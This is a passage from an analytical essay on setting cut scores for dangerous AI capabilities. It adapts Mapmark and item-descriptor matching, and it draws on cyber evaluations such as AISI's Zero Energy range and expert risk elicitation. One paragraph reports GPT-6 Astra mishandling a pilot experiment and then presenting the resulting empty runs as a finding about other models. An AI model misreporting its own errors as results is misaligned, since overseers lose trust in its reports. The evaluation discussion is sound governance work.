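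The right rule depends on the threat. If a person or another program can do the easy parts of an attack, strength in the hard domain may be enough. If the capability threshold concerns attacks without human help, weakness in the easy domain might stop the model. Organisers should first check that the low score did not come from refusals or a faulty test setup, since either could make a capable model look weak.

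Each separate cut also rests on fewer tasks. With 20 tasks in each domain, a score of 60 percent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain a score 35 points above the prediction, but it could easily explain a score 12 points above the hard domain's cut. Using several cuts also makes a false alarm more likely. If a harmless model had an independent 5 percent chance of passing each of three cuts by luck, it would have a 14 percent chance of passing at least one.

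Mapmark could produce domain cuts with a small change to Round 2. Panelists would choose a row for each domain instead of one row for the whole chart. This would spare them the compromise that the NAEP panelists faced when they wanted a higher score in one domain and a lower score in another. A less demanding option is to keep the single cut but require a review whenever a domain score is far above the prediction. A margin of 20 points would trigger a review of the model in the example.

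Analysts could also estimate several abilities for each model instead of one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends Epoch's approach to four skills and adds groups of humans to the scale. It uses several skills partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, and a single difficulty scale cannot represent that. A panel would probably find separate cut scores for each domain easier to use, because panelists can see the tasks behind each score.

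### Evidence from real models

Real models have uneven profiles too, though usually less so than in the example. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a general index value of 166, two points above Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Astra would meet a general cut score of 165 and Fable 5.1 would not, even if the panel mainly cared about software. The pattern was not new for Anthropic's models. Epoch AI found in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) that most generations of Claude had done better on software than their general index values predicted.

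A high index value also does not show that a model meets a standard set for people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch, against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the models met it, including the two at the top of the index.

Epoch had run a similar test on earlier models. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, with 65 percent of the points on Epoch's grading lists. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The study used only 11 tasks, so a few unusual results could noticeably change an average.

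Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, and 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. This kind of mistake matters for a threshold on AI research, but a benchmark that only checks whether code runs could miss it.

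Epoch's results add a difficulty that the invented example lacks, since the example's chart already included the hard domain. If a panel's suite contains no tasks that require research judgment, no display of its domains can reveal a weakness in research judgment. The organisers would have to add a hand-graded domain, use several graders and check how closely they agree.

Epoch's grading already has something like a cut score at 100 percent, where the group would be content to automate a task. An average below that is harder to interpret because some points on a grading list are easier to earn than others. Hong and colleagues caution that 65 percent doesn't necessarily mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work.

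### The case for domain scores

These examples also show why Mapmark is worth considering. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field. A panel that saw only the total would have no reason to look further. With a domain chart, the panel would also have a prediction for each skill, and could compare a model's results with the nearest row in a few minutes.

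Domain scores would also discourage panelists from relying too much on one memorable task. A model might solve a difficult challenge because it had seen a similar flaw in training. In a domain of 20 tasks, that success adds five percentage points to the score, and the other 19 tasks show whether the model has the skill more generally.

Domain averages are less suitable when a task is very close to the harm itself. If a model breaks into a fully protected system without help, averaging that success with 19 failures may understate the danger, because an attacker may need only one success. Averages are better suited to tasks that represent a wider skill, such as questions about failed laboratory experiments. A panel could list the few results that would each be enough to require safeguards, and use domain scores for everything else.

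Organisers who could not build good domains might borrow the version of Mapmark that ACT used for economics. Panelists would read complete records of what models near the cut score did across the suite, instead of pupils' test booklets. This would take less preparation and would show mistakes of judgment that can't be seen in a percentage. But with only one or two models near the cut, panelists could easily mistake one model's peculiar strengths for those of any model at that level.

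## What would item-descriptor matching need to set a cut score for AI?

Item-descriptor matching can start with much less data than Mapmark, because experts can compare a task with a written level before any model has attempted it. But the result depends more on the descriptors, and developers did not write their thresholds for this purpose. The organisers would have to turn the threshold into descriptors, recruit experts to match tasks to them, and use measured difficulty to place the cut score.

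### Turning a threshold into descriptors

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a good one to practise on. A model meets it by either exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems or carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. If one descriptor combined both conditions, panelists would be unsure how to match a task that requires only one of them. Each condition therefore needs its own descriptor and set of tasks.

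The second condition contains several requirements that an expert could look for in a task. The wording below is invented, but it shows the kind of detail panelists would need.

| Skill | Below the threshold (B) | At the threshold (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Follows a plan supplied by the testers | Works out every step from a one-sentence goal |
| Finding a route | Uses a published or planted weakness | Finds a route that nobody planted or published |
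| Extent of the attack | Completes one stage | Goes from first access to the final objective |
| Defences | Defeats a weakly defended target | Defeats a target with a stated list of defences |

Panelists need the B column because they have to decide which description fits better. Language testers have found it hard to describe what someone who deserves to fail can do. Level B is easier to describe for AI, since it consists of things that weaker models already do.

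A task could still demand H-level planning against B-level defences. The condition requires all four skills together, so the simplest rule is to match a task to H only if it meets every line in the H column. The organisers should agree on a rule before the meeting. In the CRESST evaluation of NAEP, which had no such rule, most of the grade 8 questions matched statements from at least two levels.

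The panelists should be people from several employers who attack or defend such systems for a living. Each would work alone at first and note which words in the descriptor they based the match on. They should not know which models had solved a task. Every page of the booklet would list the tools, time limit, number of attempts and active defences, because changing any of these can change the level. For a task that takes an expert 12 hours, panelists would have to read a worked solution instead of attempting the task.

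After the discussion, analysts would order each domain's tasks by measured difficulty and look for the threshold region. They would still have to choose a response probability.

### What Zero Energy covered

A December 2026 result shows how much a match can depend on test conditions. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, and no planted route for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

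AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the results are particularly relevant to the second condition, a new attack from a high-level goal. The table compares that condition with the test.

| Part of the condition | What the test showed | What remained untested |
|---|---|---|
| High-level goal | The models worked without human help | Little |
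| Novel strategy | They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools | Whether they could do the same on very different networks |
| End to end | They compromised the network without starting credentials | Breaking in from outside, because a setup error gave them extra internal access |
| Hardened target | The network had automated controls, and experts had reviewed its design | A security team that responds, cloud systems and real users |

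AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and without internet access. Switching off safeguards makes sense in a test of capability, but the results then do not describe the version available to the public. The lack of internet access may have made the task harder. AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

The successes were reliable. If the runs were independent, a model with a two-in-three chance of success on each would succeed 12 times in a row less than 1 percent of the time. But all 12 runs were attacks on the same network, so a panel would have only one task to match.

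This is strong evidence that both models can take over a defended network once they have a foothold. A panel whose H descriptor allowed a starting foothold could match the task to H. If the descriptor required an attack from outside, the task would belong in B, however well the models performed. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which would give a panel two clearly different tasks to match.

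Zero Energy cannot establish the first condition, because it is a single simulated network and the condition concerns "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI used other evidence for that condition, including its experts' tests on a browser and an operating system.

### Tasks that already have levels

AISI labels its shorter cyber tasks by human skill, as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert. There are 95 tasks across these four difficulty tiers, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The labels are close to item-descriptor matches, but they describe the person who could do a task, while a capability threshold describes what a model could do in the world. AISI cautions that even its expert tasks test skills in isolation, while real attacks link dozens of steps. Many expert tasks might therefore belong below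 the threshold. A panel that borrowed the labels would also need to know who assigned them and how often independent raters agreed.

Labels can disagree with measured difficulty too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates for the four levels of FrontierCyber, its suite of attacks on real software and hardware:

| Label | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
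| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, and Sol's results barely differed across the first three labels. Only the Elite results differ clearly from the rest for both models. The labels may still describe a real property of the tasks, such as how well protected a target is. But in an ordered item booklet, Medium and Hard tasks would probably be thoroughly mixed, and the threshold region between them could cover much of the suite.

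Detailed rubrics might make labels more consistent. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 demands a task can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a description and three example tasks for every level. A question about what someone falsely believes might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

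Five people rated a sample of tasks. Their agreement on the 18 demands ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 and averaged 0.83, on an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random answers would produce. If random answers fall equally often on each of six levels, 0.83 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 of a level. That is good enough to describe a large collection of tasks, but a bit loose for deciding whether one task is just above or below a threshold.

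The five raters then agreed on a level for each task, and Zhou and colleagues compared these levels with those from the AI model GPT-4o. The average agreement was 0.86, but the paper calls this figure the same agreement index in one place and a Spearman correlation in another. The difference matters for a cut score because a Spearman correlation compares only the order of the ratings, so it would be perfect even if GPT-4o placed every task one level too high.

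GPT-4o alone labelled the full set of 16,108 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. No human panel could do that at a reasonable cost. For a few dozen dangerous-capability tasks, though, the saving is small and an error could decide whether a model gets stronger safeguards. It would be safer to have experts make the matches and use a model's ratings to choose which tasks they should review again.

The rubrics also help with the shortage of AI test-takers, because they make it possible to calculate a model's ability without using any other model's results. For each demand, Zhou and colleagues plot one model's success rate against the rated level, using only tasks where no other demand is rated higher. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

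A matching panel should be careful about using these levels to order its booklet, however, because the order and the matches would then both come from reading the tasks. Measured difficulty is useful partly because it can show that the experts misjudged a task. Two science questions, for example, looked hard but were easy for German adults. Without measured difficulty, a task that looked hard but was easy for models could be placed among the H tasks without anyone noticing.

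Zhou and colleagues' rubrics also rate separately how unusual a task is, how long it takes and how easily someone could guess the answer, and these three features would transfer well. Ten simple sums that all have to be right are harder than one, but they require no more mathematical skill. Likewise, a long cyber task can be hard because it offers many chances to make a mistake. Separate ratings would help panelists explain why such a task was in the wrong part of the booklet.

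The OECD (2025) has written level descriptors for AI. Its AI Capability Indicators consist of nine scales, including language, problem solving, creativity and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, with a short description of what systems at each level can do "accurately and consistently". That phrase serves the same purpose as a response probability but doesn't give a number.

Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the technical report behind the indicators, and another 25 reviewed them. Those numbers do not show how often independent raters would give a system the same level. The OECD also rates AI systems directly against the descriptions, whereas a matching panel rates tasks and then checks which ones a model can do. Direct rating is quicker and works where tests are scarce. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* notes that benchmark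 data are limited in many areas, especially social reasoning and physical dexterity, and that the OECD plans formal expert surveys.

The OECD's general scales would be too broad for a decision about cyberattacks or pathogens. They are more useful as an example of how to write the levels below a threshold. Their ratings of AI systems date from November 2024. Descriptors can stay in use after such ratings go out of date, which is another reason to keep them separate from judgments about particular systems.

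### What success on a task implies

Even perfect matches would not show whether the skills in the H descriptor make serious harm more likely. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts a version of that question. They chose five of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five.

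The experts imagined a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company and, without AI, had a 25 percent chance of successfully creating and deploying malware. For each task, the experts estimated what that chance would be if the criminals had an AI model and the task was the hardest one the model could solve. Each expert wrote an estimate alone, saw and discussed the estimates of the other experts in their group, and then revised their own. This took 15 minutes per task.

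Nine experts took part. Two left after the first hour, and Murray and colleagues dropped two others who had misread the question, so only five remained for the harder tasks. The experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 percent with the models of that time and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

The second range is wide largely because the two groups disagreed. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills and would benefit greatly from a model that could solve such problems. Group B thought the challenges were too tidy to reveal much about real malware. For the second task, which had taken people 42 minutes, group A's final estimates average 41.5 percent and group B's about 28 percent.

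Suppose a regulator wanted stronger safeguards once the chance reached 40 percent. Group A's average passes that limit at the second task. Group B's average is still 30 percent at the third task, which took people 123 minutes. Panels drawn from the two groups would set very different cut scores.

Matching would not reveal this disagreement. Both groups could agree that a task requires getting past a firewall and match it to the same level, yet disagree about how much that skill helps a criminal. High agreement among matching panelists could therefore make the organisers too confident in the cut score. The organisers would do better to hold an exercise like Murray and colleagues' first and use its results to decide which skills belong in the H descriptor.

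The experts in the study also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a task every time or only once, and about how many attempts it had. Some felt pressure to raise their estimates with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. An ordered item booklet could have a similar effect on matches, so some panelists should see the tasks in random order as a check.

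Human solving time was an imperfect guide as well. One expert's estimate fell from 45 to 40 percent between the second and third tasks, even though the third had taken people almost three times as long. The expert thought the third task was more tedious but required less creativity.

More time would probably help. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar procedure in which experts also make estimates at five levels of benchmark task. Its two rounds take place over a longer period, with experts working at different times and giving an uncertainty range for each estimate.

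### Two domains and two cut scores

Suppose a panel has 12 network tasks and 12 software tasks, each numbered from easiest to hardest within its domain. The panel agrees on these matches:

| Domain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | B | B | B | B | H | B | H | H | B | H | H | H |
| Software | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | H | H | H | H |

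In the network domain, the threshold region starts at task 5, the first match to H. It ends at task 9, just before the first run of three H matches. If each task's location equals its number, the midpoint is 7. The software domain has no threshold region because the matches change only once, so the cut score goes at task 9.

A single booklet would need one scale for all 24 tasks. Suppose each network task is as hard as the software task with the same number. Merging the lists then gives a region from 5 to 9 and a cut score of 7. In the software domain, every task up to 8 is below the threshold, so the pooled cut score would flag models that could not reliably do any of the software tasks matched to H.

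Now suppose the software tasks are six points harder for models, so they run from 7 to 18. The software cut score moves to 15, while the network cut score stays at 7. In the merged booklet, easy software tasks matched to B sit beside hard network tasks matched to H. The region runs from 5 to 14 and covers 16 of the 24 tasks.

| Software tasks | Network cut | Software cut | Pooled cut |
|---|---|---|---|
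| Equally hard | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Six points harder | 7 | 15 | 9.5 |

The pooled cut of 9.5 is too high for networks and much too low for software. A model at 8 would not be flagged, even though it has passed the network cut. A model at 10 would be flagged even if its software skills were far below the threshold. The wide region arose only because the two domains reach the threshold at different difficulties. The panelists made no mistakes and may have agreed about every task.

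Separate regions also help the organisers see which tasks to investigate. They might find that network task 9 is hard because it is long, or that models had seen the solution to task 5. In a pooled booklet, these oddities would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary difference between domains.

Twelve tasks are very few for this method, though. If the panel changed its match for network task 9 to H, tasks 7 to 9 would form a run of three Hs. The region would shrink to tasks 5 and 6, and the cut score would fall from 7 to 5.5. If the panel instead changed task 12 to B, there would be no run of three Hs and the region would have no upper end. Even the clean software cut is somewhat suspect, because panelists who simply matched early tasks to B and later ones to H would produce the same pattern.

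### Requiring a share of the tasks

When the organisers have too few results to estimate difficulty, they could require safeguards once a model solves a certain share of the tasks matched to H. This needs no scale, statistical model or response probability, and a new model's result is available as soon as it has attempted the tasks.

Choosing the share then becomes the difficult judgment. The example has six network tasks at H. If models solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, a model meets a required share of one half when it reaches task 8, two thirds at task 10, and three quarters at task 11. The organisers would not know these points, because they turned to the method for lack of difficulty estimates. They would have to defend the share by weighing the harm from missing a dangerous model against the harm from restricting a safe one, which is a decision for policymakers more than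 for hackers or biologists.

Having few tasks makes the choice of required share rather crude. With four software tasks at H, a required share of 75 percent means solving three, and 80 percent means solving all four. A model with a 75 percent chance of solving each task would solve fewer than three about a quarter of the time if it had one attempt at each.

AISI's results show how the decision about a model near the cut score could depend on which measurement is used. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of 99 percent on practitioner tasks and 71.4 percent on expert ones. AISI first reported 73 percent for Claude Mythos Preview on expert tasks, but 68.6 percent in the later comparison with GPT-5.5. If the required share were 70 percent, Mythos Preview would need safeguards based on the first figure but not the second. At 60 percent,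 both models would need them based on any of these figures.

The share also depends on which tasks are in the suite. A model that solves three of six H tasks scores 50 percent. If the organisers add four easier tasks that also match H, and the model solves them all, its score rises to 70 percent without any change in its abilities. A cut score on a scale would be less sensitive to this, because analysts could adjust for the new tasks' difficulty.

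The method also relies entirely on the labels. On FrontierCyber, a required share of 35 percent would place GPT-6 Astra at the Hard level but not at Medium. Difficulty estimates would at least give someone a reason to re-examine the tasks. Under a simple share rule, the organisers would have to decide whether a model can reach a level without passing the one below. For a dangerous capability, counting the higher level would be safer, and the organisers could then find out why the model did worse on the supposedly easier tasks.
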